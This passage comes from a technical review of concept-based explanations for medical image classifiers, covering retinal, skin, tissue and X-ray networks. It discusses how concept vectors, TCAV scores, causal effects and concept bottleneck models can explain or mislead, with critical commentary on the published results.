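For eyes with plus disease, median curvature had the highest Br score, at 1.0. Median tortuosity and mean point diameter both scored 0.56. For normal eyes, mean point diameter was the most important concept, with a score of −0.99.

The chapter reproduces these Br scores from a 2019 study in which the researchers fitted the vectors to one class at a time. The R² values in the table above are for different vectors, fitted to normal and plus eyes together, so they don't show how good the vectors behind the Br scores were. A measure varies less within one class than across two, which usually makes a regression harder to fit.

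The chapter gives two conflicting explanations of the −0.99 score. According to the figure caption, a negative score means that a *decrease* in the measure shifts the output towards the class in question. On that reading, narrower vessels make "normal" more likely, which fits the medical definition of plus disease. According to the main text, an *increase* in diameter shifts the prediction towards "normal". The caption is almost certainly right, because it also agrees with the positive score for diameter in plus eyes. A clinician who read only the main text would therefore get the effect of vessel diameter backwards.

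The use of this diameter measure was also unclear to the ophthalmologists, and the chapter leaves open its importance for normal eyes. Vessels dilate in plus disease, so width should have some effect. However, the mean width over a whole image also depends on how many thin vessels the U-Net detects. If it misses the faint ones in a blurred photograph, the mean goes up even though no vessel is dilated. Comparing the measure in sharp and blurred photographs of the same eye would test this.

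The chapter gives two local explanations, one for an eye with plus disease that the network misclassified as pre-plus and one for a normal eye that it classified correctly. Each explanation shows the photograph, the vessel mask, the three class probabilities, the values of the six measures and the network's sensitivity to each measure. For the misclassified eye, higher curvature and tortuosity would have raised the probability of plus.

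That explanation shows the ophthalmologist how tortuosity affects the network's prediction, but not why the network got this eye wrong. More tortuosity would presumably raise the plus probability of many eyes, including some that the network classified correctly. The rest of the display may be more helpful. If the photograph shows a twisted vessel that is missing from the mask, the error came from the U-Net. If the mask is complete and the measured tortuosity is low for a plus eye, the case may be borderline, and three experts could well disagree about it too.

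The chapter concludes that the scores reflect clinical expectations, because curvature and tortuosity matter for plus disease. But the classifier receives only the vessel mask, without haemorrhages, pigmentation or retinal colour, so it could hardly depend on anything but vessel geometry. The study could at most show which aspects of that geometry mattered, and all six concepts describe bending or width. A mask also shows how many vessels there are, how far they extend and where the U-Net left gaps. Total vessel length would be an easy concept to add, and a high score for it would suggest that the network was partly responding to image quality or the area the camera covered.

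### From findings to diagnoses

Other retinal systems build the findings into the model. *An interpretable and interactive deep learning algorithm for a clinically applicable retinal fundus diagnosis system* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to detect 15 findings, such as haemorrhage and drusen (yellow deposits under the retina), and then to diagnose eight conditions from the features it uses to detect those findings. The team, which included the company VUNO, used 103,262 images from 47,764 patients. Fifty-seven ophthalmologists labelled the images, with three independent readings for each.

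To explain a diagnosis, Son and colleagues calculate a counterfactual attribution ratio (CAR). It compares the odds of a disease if a finding were almost certainly present with the odds if it were almost certainly absent:

L(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

CAR = exp([L(1 − ε) − L(ε)] · (v · w))

The vector w contains the finding's weights, scaled to length 1, and works like a CAV. The vector v contains the disease's weights on the same features, and ε is a small probability that stands for "almost certainly absent". The dot product v · w is the conceptual sensitivity of the raw disease score. It is the same for every image, as is usual in the last layer before the output.

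If v · w is 0.25 and ε is 0.01, L(0.99) − L(0.01) is 9.19 and the CAR is exp(2.30), so the finding multiplies the odds of the disease by about 10. But with an ε of 0.001, the CAR for the same network would be about 32. The published formula also leaves out the original length of the finding's weight vector, which determines how far the features have to move to change the finding from absent to present. Ratios for different findings are therefore comparable only if those lengths are similar.

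For a single image, Son and colleagues replace 1 − ε with the network's predicted probability of the finding, so the ratio is close to 1 when that probability is low. This avoids a common misreading of conceptual sensitivity, which can be high even for a lesion the eye doesn't have.

The CARs largely agreed with odds ratios calculated from the ophthalmologists' own labels. These ratios show how much more often a disease occurs with a finding than without it. The network linked diabetic retinopathy to haemorrhages and hard exudates, and suspected glaucoma to changes in the optic disc and defects in the nerve fibre layer. Some agreement was inevitable, since the network had learned from labels by the same ophthalmologists.

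In one exception, the ophthalmologists' labels linked macular holes to epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar tissue on the retina, because the two often occur together. The network did not link them, and it may be the better guide here, since they are different findings. An odds ratio measures how often two labels coincide, which isn't necessarily how a doctor reasons. In another exception, the network seemed to give too little weight to soft exudates and vascular abnormalities in diabetic retinopathy. Son and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few examples.

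The diagnosis also depends on information that the named findings leave out. The labels had a single category for haemorrhage, but the features behind it still separated the small dots and blots of diabetic retinopathy from the broad, flame-shaped bleeding of a blocked retinal vein. Son and colleagues present this as a strength, and it surely helps accuracy. But CAR only measures movement between "haemorrhage" and "no haemorrhage", so if the shape of the bleeding decided between two diagnoses, the explanation would list haemorrhage for both and omit the shape.

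Detection of findings was also less reliable outside the team's own hospital. The average AUC for findings fell from 0.980 on the in-house test set to 0.915 on the public MESSIDOR collection, where the network detected drusen in only 42.5% of the images that had them. The average AUC for diseases fell less, from 0.992 to 0.959. A clinician in a new hospital might therefore get a correct diagnosis with an incomplete list of reasons. She can change the score of a finding, and the system immediately recalculates the diagnosis. Son and colleagues gave examples of this but did not measure whether it helps.

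*An Interpretable System for Screening the Severity Level of Retinopathy in Premature Infants* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that follows the steps of the clinical guideline for retinopathy of prematurity. It determines the stage from the type of lesion and the zone from the lesion's distance to the optic disc, and a separate classifier detects plus disease. A fixed rule then uses all three to classify the disease as mild or severe. On 136 eyes, the AUC for severity was 0.95. The system shows the lesions on a panoramic image of the retina, so an ophthalmologist can check the stage and zone.

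Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the plus disease result in the same way. Under their rule, a stage 2 lesion in zone II is severe if the eye has plus disease and mild if it doesn't, so for infants with such lesions the assessment depends on the one component without an explanation. Concept vectors for tortuosity and vessel width could be fitted to the plus disease classifier without retraining it.

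## When does a concept explanation mislead?

In plus disease, the retinal vessels usually become wider and more tortuous together. A vector fitted to tortuosity may therefore also point towards wider vessels, and an ophthalmologist who read that tortuosity had raised the score couldn't tell whether width was the real reason. This problem, called entanglement, is one of several ways a concept vector can fit its data well and still misrepresent the network.

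### Two features in one vector

Suppose one activation in a layer tracks how coarse the nuclei's texture is, and none tracks their area. In the patches used to fit the concept vector for area, larger nuclei usually also have coarser texture. The regression therefore predicts area from texture, and the vector points along the texture activation. The explanation will be that larger nuclei raise the tumour score, although enlarging the nuclei without changing their texture would not change the score.

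In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) studied entanglement using artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes. He compared vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive, and when red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost interchangeable.

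In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class of striped triangles, even though that class is defined only by pattern and shape. Nicolson argues that the network probably didn't use colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test images of striped triangles. But if every red object in the test images was a triangle, the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Testing it on red striped squares would have been a better way to check whether it used colour.

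One medical example is a network that separates melanoma from benign skin lesions with an AUC of 0.91. The concepts were signs that dermatologists look for, many of them split into regular and irregular versions, as with blood vessels. Each concept activation vector (CAV) was fitted to 70 images of its concept. With random images for comparison, the linear classifiers used to find the CAVs were right on only 50% to 65% of unseen images, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing with lesions that lacked the structure altogether raised this to between 60% and 75%.

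With this improvement, however, vectors with opposite meanings were often among the most similar. The vector for regular vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels and zero or less with all the others. Nicolson attributed this to both vectors coming from the same comparison images, which showed lesions without visible vessels. Both vectors therefore probably represented "vessels are visible" as much as "regular" or "irregular". He concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores.

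Better examples can reduce entanglement. An analyst could compare regular vessels directly with irregular ones, or balance the other features between the two sets of examples, as Storås and Sundgaard did with retinal lesions. For a continuous measure such as nuclear area, the analyst can pick patches in which area and texture are unrelated, or subtract the part of the area that texture predicts before fitting the vector. These methods all require some images in which the features don't occur together, such as patches with large, smooth nuclei.

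### Different layers, different answers

An analyst also has to choose a layer, and a concept can have different scores in different layers. Nicolson calls two vectors consistent if moving along one in an earlier layer has the same effect as moving along the other in a later layer:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂, for every image

Here a is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f is the part of the network between the two layers, and v₁ and v₂ are the concept vectors. The condition can hold if f is linear, but networks contain nonlinear steps, and a common one replaces negative numbers with zero. If an activation is 2 for one image, adding 1 raises the result from 2 to 3. If it is −3 for another image, adding 1 gives −2, and the result stays at zero. So v₂ would have to be 1 for the first image and 0 for the second. Nicolson proves that a nonlinear f can meet the condition only if it is the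 sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly along v₁, which a trained network is very unlikely to contain.

TCAV scores can contradict each other between layers of the same network, even when linear classifiers recognise the concept accurately in each layer. In a test with artificial images, these classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer. Yet the TCAV scores suggested that crosses made the class "solid red squares" more likely in one layer and less likely in the next. In a melanoma network, the scores suggested that a ruler in the image raised the melanoma score in one layer and lowered it in another. A developer would want to rule out rulers as a shortcut, but the accuracy of the linear classifiers for rulers differed by less than one percentage point between those layers, so it gave no reason to trust one result over the other.

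The two scores don't necessarily contradict each other, since each layer may represent a different aspect of the concept, but a dermatologist still can't learn from them whether rulers matter. Because the score depends on the layer, an analyst who tries several layers and publishes one can choose the answer. Nicolson recommends testing several layers, and publishing all the results would remove that choice. Graziani and colleagues don't name the layer they used for their breast tissue scores, so readers can't tell whether the signs of those scores would hold elsewhere in the network.

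### The same concept in a different place

Without pooling, a layer has separate activations for each position in the image, so a concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears. Nicolson shows this by measuring the vector's strength at each position, as the length of the part that belongs to that position. For the dermatological signs, the vectors were strongest in the centre, where the photographs show the lesion. The vector for dark borders was strong only at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made this vector more accurate but barely changed the pattern.

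A concept's position in the image can also change the explanation. For a class of striped triangles on the left of the image, the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, but those for stripes and triangles on the right often scored no better than chance. A vector fitted to centred lesions might likewise be of little use for explaining a photograph with the lesion near the edge.

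Global pooling largely solves this problem because it gives every position the same weight. But it also discards information about position, which matters for some clinical features, such as the zone of a lesion in retinopathy of prematurity.

### Other images, another explanation

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one network using two collections of concept images, ADE20k and Pascal. The network recognises 365 types of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers fitted one CAV to each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, which is close to a right angle.

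Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which predicts the network's output from the concepts that people have marked in each image. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road. The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the two datasets contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

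They advise using concept images that resemble the network's training data. The tumour classifier's concept vectors clearly depart from this advice, since they came from breast tissue and most of the classifier's training patches came from lymph nodes. But a low cosine similarity between two concept vectors doesn't prove that the explanations differ. Conceptual sensitivity depends only on the part of the vector that lies along the gradient, so two vectors can differ in every other direction and still give the same sensitivity. Comparing the sensitivities from both collections would show whether the explanations differ.

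Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, ran a similar test on two large collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. They fitted the vectors in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and used diagnoses as concepts. Each vector came from 250 X-rays with the diagnosis and 250 without. These are the average cosine similarities for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung:

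| Vectors compared | Single vectors | Averages of several vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Both from NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Both from CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| One from each | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Maksudov and colleagues call the concept vectors stable because their similarity of 0.27 is above that of random vectors, which was about zero, give or take 0.03. But 0.27 still corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees between two vectors for the same diagnosis from the same collection. Averaging removes nearly all of the disagreement within each collection, so that disagreement was noise from the choice of images. The gap that remains between the collections must have another source, such as different patients, equipment or labels. Averaging is worthwhile and takes little computation, but it can't make a vector from one hospital valid in another.

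### Does a high R² rule this out?

Measuring R² on unseen images exposes concept vectors that fit only noise, such as those for the Euler number. It doesn't detect entanglement, because the unseen images usually come from the same collection as the images used to fit the vectors and contain the same correlations.

If area and texture have a Pearson correlation of 0.7 across the patches, a layer that tracks only texture predicts area with an R² of 0.7² = 0.49, on both old and new patches. That is slightly higher than the 0.46 that the tumour classifier's last layer reached without pooling.

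A good fit also doesn't prevent the other failures. Nicolson's contradictory scores came from layers with accurate vectors, as did Ramaswamy and colleagues' nearly perpendicular vectors. R² on unseen images can therefore rule out some vectors, but a high value isn't enough to accept the rest. A harder test would use patches in which the usual correlation between nuclear size and texture is absent or reversed, with large smooth nuclei and small coarse ones. If the R² for area fell sharply on these patches, the vector was mostly measuring texture.

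### Concepts that are harder than the diagnosis

Explaining the scene "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" assumes that the network detects the toilet and infers the room from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this because many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the features of a standard network and compared the precision of these classifiers with that of the scene classifier, after adjusting for how common each label was. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five concepts (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were harder to learn than "bathroom". The researchers argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

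The melanoma results raise the same doubt. Linear classifiers detected rulers and dark edges with 80% to 90% accuracy, but most dermatological signs with only 60% to 75%, so the network's activations encoded the possible shortcuts more clearly than the medical signs.

A network can reach an accurate diagnosis from concepts that it detects poorly. Suppose five signs are always present in melanoma and never in benign lesions. If a network detects each sign correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote over the five gives the right diagnosis about 90% of the time. The diagnosis is more accurate than the detection of any single sign, even though it is based only on the signs. Poor detection of a concept is therefore a reason to check it with another method, but doesn't prove that the network ignores it.

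### Concepts without a single direction

A concept can also look hard to learn because it doesn't correspond to a single direction in a layer's activations. Suppose that a layer has two activations, and that images with haemorrhages lie near (1, 1) if the bleeding is dotted and near (−1, −1) if it is flame-shaped. Images without haemorrhages lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The four groups are easy to tell apart, but no straight line separates the images with haemorrhages from those without, so no CAV can represent the concept.

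Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the direction with a region. They start from a measure of closeness k(h, h′), which is large when two lists of activations are similar, and define the concept density at a point h:

density(h) = average of k(h, h′) over images with the concept − average of k(h, h′) over images without it

The concept density is positive where images with the concept are more common than images without it. In practice, a trained support vector classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, marks out this region. The TCAR score, the counterpart to TCAV, is the fraction of a class's images that lie inside the region.

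Concept activation regions detected concepts more accurately than CAVs did in networks for digits, heartbeats and birds. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of each class that has the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. They take this as evidence that TCAR explains the network more faithfully. But the benchmark favours TCAR because TCAR estimates that share, while TCAV concerns the concept's effect on the output. A network may not use a concept even when every image in a class contains it.

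The prostate cancer example has a similar limitation. A network used the records of 171,942 men to predict deaths from the disease, and its activations separated the five grades of the cancer with 90% to 100% accuracy. Doctors work out the grade from two Gleason scores, and the network received both as inputs, so its activations were almost certain to contain the grade. The example also used a linear boundary to separate the grades.

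### What the list leaves out

An accurate vector for every concept on a list still leaves open how much of the decision the list covers. Crabbé and van der Schaar mention earlier work that treats this as a question of sufficiency: do the concept scores alone contain what the network needs for its prediction? A common way to measure this is to train a small model to make the diagnosis from the concept scores and compare it with the full network:

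completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of full network − accuracy of guessing)

The tumour classifier was right 92.4% of the time. If its four nuclear measures alone gave 75% accuracy, and guessing gave 50%, completeness would be 0.25 / 0.424 = 0.59. The four measures would then account for a little over half of the network's accuracy above guessing. Br scores can't be used to detect such a gap because of how they are scaled.

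A high completeness can be misleading too. In a layer of 64 activations, any 64 independent directions, even random ones, preserve everything in the layer and give a completeness of 1. It is therefore useful to compare the concepts with the same number of random vectors. Concept scores can also carry information about the diagnosis beyond the concepts themselves, which researchers call leakage in bottleneck models. Ramaswamy and colleagues' simpler method avoids this by using the concepts that people have marked in the images instead of scores from the activations.

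A longer list of concepts soon becomes hard to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of a single bedroom that uses 37 concepts, including the bed and a flower. In their study of 125 online participants, people recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the explanation had eight concepts and 57% when it had 32. Pathologists know their own vocabulary better, but they also have less time for each image.

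### Correlation and cause

Even a complete list can contain concepts that only accompany the real cause. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani and colleagues asked whether a decision would change if the nuclei were larger, which is a causal question. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, answer such questions by changing the image:

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(concept present)] − E[f(image) | do(concept absent)]

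E is the average over images, and f is the classifier's output. "Do" means adding or removing the concept while leaving everything else unchanged. Without "do", the formula would compare images that have the concept with images that lack it, and those may differ in many other ways.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of a horizontal bar from pictures of a vertical one. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar left the network's output unchanged, so colour had no causal effect, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. This is probably because most green bars were vertical, so the vector for "green" also pointed towards "vertical".

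They then varied the link between colour and direction. Since recolouring every bar is rarely possible with real concepts, they also estimated the effect with a generative model, which learns to draw images with or without a concept:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from altered test images | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
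| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The table is a little unfair to TCAV, because the score of 0.76 was never meant to measure the size of an effect. But a reader who took the score as evidence that the network used colour would be wrong. TCAR would also mislead this reader, because it would place most of the vertical bars in the region for green.

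Developers can easily test some medical concepts this way, for example by pasting a ruler into a photograph or erasing a watermark and running the classifier again. But enlarging the nuclei in a patch requires a generative model, which learns from images with the same correlations and so may also coarsen the nuclei. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking the estimate in two ways. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing an irrelevant label should have almost none. They stress that passing both checks doesn't prove the estimate is right.

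Some changes are impossible even in principle, such as altering texture contrast while keeping texture correlation and grey-level variance fixed.

Concept vectors can also be used to alter images. Maksudov and colleagues added the vector for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) to the compressed version of an X-ray, and the heart was larger in the image the autoencoder rebuilt. To check whether the right region had changed, they measured how closely the changed area overlapped with outlines of the disease, where 1 is a perfect match. The averaged NIH vector scored 0.36 for cardiomegaly, against 0.29 for an earlier method that follows a classifier's gradient. For atelectasis it scored only 0.04, against 0.10 for the earlier method. Atelectasis is smaller and appears in different parts of the lung, which a single direction may not capture.

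Pictures that an autoencoder generates by changing an image along a concept vector are a good way to inspect the vector. If the vector for nuclear area also made the nuclei coarser, a pathologist could see it at once. The pictures don't show what a classifier uses, because the autoencoder is a separate network. Finding that out requires the classifier to score the image before and after the change. If the change also alters other features, a difference in score may not be due to the concept.

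### Hiding parts of the retina

Covering part of an image is a cruder intervention that needs no generative model. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) used it in *ConceptSMILE* to audit two systems that report concepts (lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc) in retinal photographs. The systems were MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model that answered questions about them. They took ten images from each of four collections, divided each image into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations.

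If a concept score is faithful, it should change more when more of the relevant area is hidden. The audit measures this with a Pearson correlation. It also compares the regions that matter for a concept before and after someone adds a date or a hospital logo to the photograph. The overlap is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. These are the ranges across the four collections:

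| System and concept | Faithfulness (correlation) | Overlap after adding a date | Overlap after adding a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 |
| MedSAM, vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 |
| Vision-language model, lesions | 0.18–0.45 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Vision-language model, vessels | 0.58–0.71 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
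| Vision-language model, optic disc | 0.17–0.38 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

No system or concept did well throughout. A date barely affected the vision-language model's lesion scores, but the scores were only weakly related to whether the lesions were visible. So an explanation can be stable without being faithful, and the two properties need separate tests.

The numbers are rough. Many of the overlaps are 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1.00, the values for two lists of five regions that have two, three, four or five in common. Averages over ten images would be unlikely to match these values so often, so some entries may come from a single image. A seventh of a retina is also a large area to hide, and it often contains vessels along with the lesion or the optic disc. The audit covers only the concept scores, because neither system made a diagnosis. Mollapour and colleagues describe the study as a proof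 of concept and note that it included no clinicians.

### Explanations that look right

In the melanoma network, the irregular and atypical signs had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope, and the results for many of the medical concepts agreed across layers. Nicolson writes that the scores alone gave some evidence that the network worked like a human expert. He rejected that reading only after comparing the concept vectors with each other and finding that they probably didn't represent their concepts. A dermatologist who saw only the scores would have had no reason to look further.

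This is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Concept explanations are especially prone to it because entanglement alone can produce the expected answer. A vector fitted to irregular streaks may point partly towards melanoma, just as the one for new retinal vessels may point towards level 4. The explanation then reproduces the textbook association in the data, whether or not the network uses the concept. The agreement with guidelines that Graziani and colleagues found for tumours is therefore weaker evidence of a faithful explanation, since even an unfaithful one was likely to show some agreement.

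Reader studies are needed to test whether such explanations make clinicians rely too much on a wrong diagnosis, but analysts can reduce the chance that a misleading explanation is believed. They can write down the expected scores in advance and include concepts that should have no effect, such as the ruler. They can also repeat the analysis on a network trained with shuffled diagnoses, which has had no chance to learn the medical signs. If experts who don't know which network is which find both explanations equally convincing, their approval of the real network's explanation is weak evidence about how that network works.

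## Can concepts be used to correct a classifier, or be built into it?

An explanation may show that a classifier depends on a watermark or barely responds to nuclear size, but it doesn't change the classifier. To improve the classifier, developers can remove some of its layers, train it to predict concepts along with the diagnosis, or design it so that it computes the diagnosis from the concepts.

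### Removing the layers that ignore size

Networks trained on ImageNet learn to ignore how large an object appears, because a dog may fill the photograph or stand at the far end of a field. This is called scale invariance. At a fixed magnification, however, the apparent size of a nucleus reflects its real size, and pathologists use it. A tissue classifier that starts from ImageNet weights inherits scale invariance and so discards this information.

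Graziani (2021), in *Interpretability of Deep Learning for Medical Image Classification*, used regression concept vectors to find out where in the network this happens. Her concept measure was the share of a photograph that the box around an object covers:

r = (box height × box width) / (image height × image width)

The researcher ran photographs of albatrosses, kites and racing cars through the pretrained network. In the albatross photographs, object size, r, ranges from 0.006, where the bird is a speck, to 0.975, where it nearly fills the frame. She averaged each feature map and fitted a regression for r at one layer after another, using the R² on unseen photographs to measure how much information about object size each layer's activations contain. She kept every input at the same number of pixels because the network can also detect the size of the image itself from the blank borders that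 its layers add, even when the image contains only noise.

Information about object size remained present through most of the network and disappeared only in the last layers before the output. Two controls support this. A network with random weights did not contain the information, and no layer could predict shuffled values of r. The first control, which the results for nuclear area lacked, suggests that training on photographs created the information.

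Graziani then cut off everything after the layer with the highest R², added a new output and trained the shortened network on breast cancer tissue. Its task was to predict the average nuclear area in patches at magnifications from 5× to 40×. Software then worked out the magnification from the predicted area, which could help with published images that don't state it. These are the averages over ten runs:

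| Network | Error in nuclear area (pixels) | Agreement with true magnification (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, pretrained | 81.9 | 0.44 |
| Inception V3, trained from scratch | 82.3 | 0.56 |
| Inception V3, pretrained and pruned | 54.9 | 0.57 |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 70.1 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50, trained from scratch | 95.7 | 0.46 |
| ResNet50, pretrained and pruned | 54.8 | 0.62 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pruning the pretrained networks reduced the error in nuclear area by a third for Inception V3 and by a fifth for ResNet50. It hardly improved ResNet50's results for magnification.

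Scale may not be the whole reason for the improvement. The last layers are also the most specialised for the network's original task of distinguishing objects such as albatrosses and racing cars, and removing them leaves fewer weights to train (51% fewer for Inception V3). Graziani compares each full network with only one pruned version. Pruning at several depths would show whether the best place to cut is where R² peaks. The task also favoured the idea, because predicting nuclear area requires information about size. The experiment did not test whether pruning improves diagnosis.

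### Concepts as extra training tasks

Pruning can preserve information that an earlier layer already contains, but it can't add any. Graziani encouraged a network to learn particular features by adding outputs that predicted them. Shared layers fed one output for "tumour" and others for nuclear area, the number of nuclei and texture contrast. Another output predicted which hospital or collection the image came from, and was used to discourage the network from learning features that identify the source. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so a network that relies on those differences may fail on slides from elsewhere.

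Each output has its own loss, a number that measures its errors. Training changes the shared weights θ in proportion to

−(λ₀ · ∂L_tumour/∂θ + Σ λ_k · α_k · ∂L_k/∂θ)

The λs set how much each task counts. For a wanted concept, α_k is 1, so training changes the shared layers to make that concept easier to predict. For the hospital, α_k is −1. Training still adjusts the hospital output's own weights to predict the hospital better, but the reversed sign changes the shared layers to make the hospital harder to predict. This is called adversarial training, and if it works, the shared activations contain little information about where a slide came from.

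The choice of λ matters a great deal. With every λ set to 1, adding nuclear area as a task gave an AUC of 0.56 on the external test images, barely better than guessing. Graziani got steadier results from a method that learns a noise level σ for each task and replaces its loss L with approximately L/(2σ²) + log σ. A task with noisy predictions then counts for less, and the logarithm stops σ from growing without limit. These are the AUCs for tumour with that method:

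| Extra tasks | Internal test images | External test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | 0.868 |
| Nuclear area | 0.834 | 0.871 |
| Number of nuclei | 0.836 | 0.890 |
| Texture contrast | 0.835 | 0.876 |
| Hospital (adversarial) | 0.822 | 0.871 |
| Number of nuclei, hospital (adversarial) | 0.841 | 0.890 |
| All four | 0.874 | 0.825 |
| Random numbers | 0.834 | 0.879 |

Graziani concludes that training with concepts improves generalisation. The last row, where the network learned to predict random numbers, makes this doubtful. She included it as a check and points out that the random numbers did worse than the concepts, but the difference is tiny. Random numbers contain nothing about tissue, yet predicting them improved results on the internal images as much as predicting nuclear area did, and improved results on the external images more. Perhaps any extra output helps by making it harder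 for the shared layers to overfit. Only predicting the number of nuclei did noticeably better than predicting random numbers on the external images, and the difference of 0.011 was smaller than the random-number result's standard deviation of 0.03. The network with all four tasks also counts against her conclusion, because it was the best on internal images but worse than the ordinary network on external ones.

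The adversarial task added little. When the model already used the number of nuclei, adding the task left the external AUC at 0.890. Graziani acknowledges this and suspects the hospital labels are the cause, because she had to label each of two collections as a single hospital although several hospitals had contributed to it. The accuracy of predicting the hospital fell from 53% to 29% during training, so traces of the hospital became weaker but probably did not vanish.

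Another caveat is that the method trains the extra tasks on the test images as well as the training images, which it can do because these tasks don't need tumour labels. This is legitimate, but the shared layers had already adapted to the images on which Graziani measured generalisation. A new hospital would have to retrain the network on its own slides to get the same advantage.

It is also unclear whether the concepts changed what the network represents. A regression on the ordinary network's activations already predicted the number of nuclei with an R² of 0.85, and training the network to predict that number raised the R² only to 0.88. The network trained on both the number of nuclei and the hospital had a negative R² for the number of nuclei, about −0.63. Yet it had the best AUC on the two test sets combined, 0.824, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary network and 0.819 for the one trained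 on random numbers. Poor performance on an extra task doesn't matter if the only goal is a better diagnosis, but it is a problem if someone wants to assure a pathologist that the network takes the number of nuclei into account.

Even perfect concept predictions wouldn't justify that assurance. The tumour output and the concept outputs share their inputs, but neither feeds into the other, so the network could count nuclei accurately without using the count in its diagnosis.

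### From image to concepts to diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, begin with a question about knee X-rays: if the model did not think there was a bone spur, would it still predict severe arthritis? An ordinary network offers no way to try this, because it has no number that stands for bone spurs. A concept bottleneck model has one. It works in two steps:

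concept scores = g(image)

diagnosis = f(concept scores)

The first part, g, is a deep network with one output for each concept. The second part, f, can be as simple as a weighted sum, and it receives the concept scores and nothing else. The training images need labels for both the concepts and the diagnosis, and developers often train both parts together with the loss

diagnosis loss + λ · concept loss

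For a simplified example, suppose the model grades bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space from 0 to 3 and calculates

severity = 0.5 + 0.6 × spurs + 0.9 × narrowing

For one knee, the model predicts 2 for spurs and 0 for narrowing, so the severity is 1.7. The radiologist agrees about the spurs but sees slight narrowing. She changes the 0 to 1, and the severity becomes 2.6. She can do this without knowing anything about activations, and she can see how much the correction changes the severity.

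The knee experiment used 36,369 X-rays and ten graded concepts that radiologists use to assess osteoarthritis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the bottleneck was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and became significantly more accurate when Koh and colleagues replaced its wrong concept scores with the correct ones. The bottleneck also predicted the concepts with smaller errors than linear probes on an ordinary network did, as expected, since only the bottleneck had been trained on them. Post-hoc methods lose this accuracy because they use the network's activations as they are.

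Such correction experiments take the replacement scores from the dataset's labels. In practice, a radiologist will sometimes replace a correct score with a wrong one, and the classifier will then use the wrong score in its diagnosis.

### Labels, accuracy and leakage

Labeling concepts takes a lot of specialists' time because they have to check every concept in every training image. A regression concept vector needs concept measures for a few hundred images, or perhaps only a few dozen, while a bottleneck usually needs them for the whole training set. That requirement left the six-lesion retinopathy bottleneck with so few images.

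Bottlenecks can be less accurate than ordinary networks, by an amount that varies between tasks. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) compares bottlenecks trained with full concept labels to an ordinary network. For types of white blood cell, the bottleneck had an F1 score of 96.1% and the ordinary network 98.9%. For melanoma, the scores were 77.1% and 95.0%, but the melanoma collection has only 200 images, so the size of that gap is uncertain. A related design called V-IP checks one concept at a time and stops when it has enough for a diagnosis. It scored 90.0% for melanoma, possibly because it can skip concepts that it predicts badly, whereas a standard bottleneck uses all of them.

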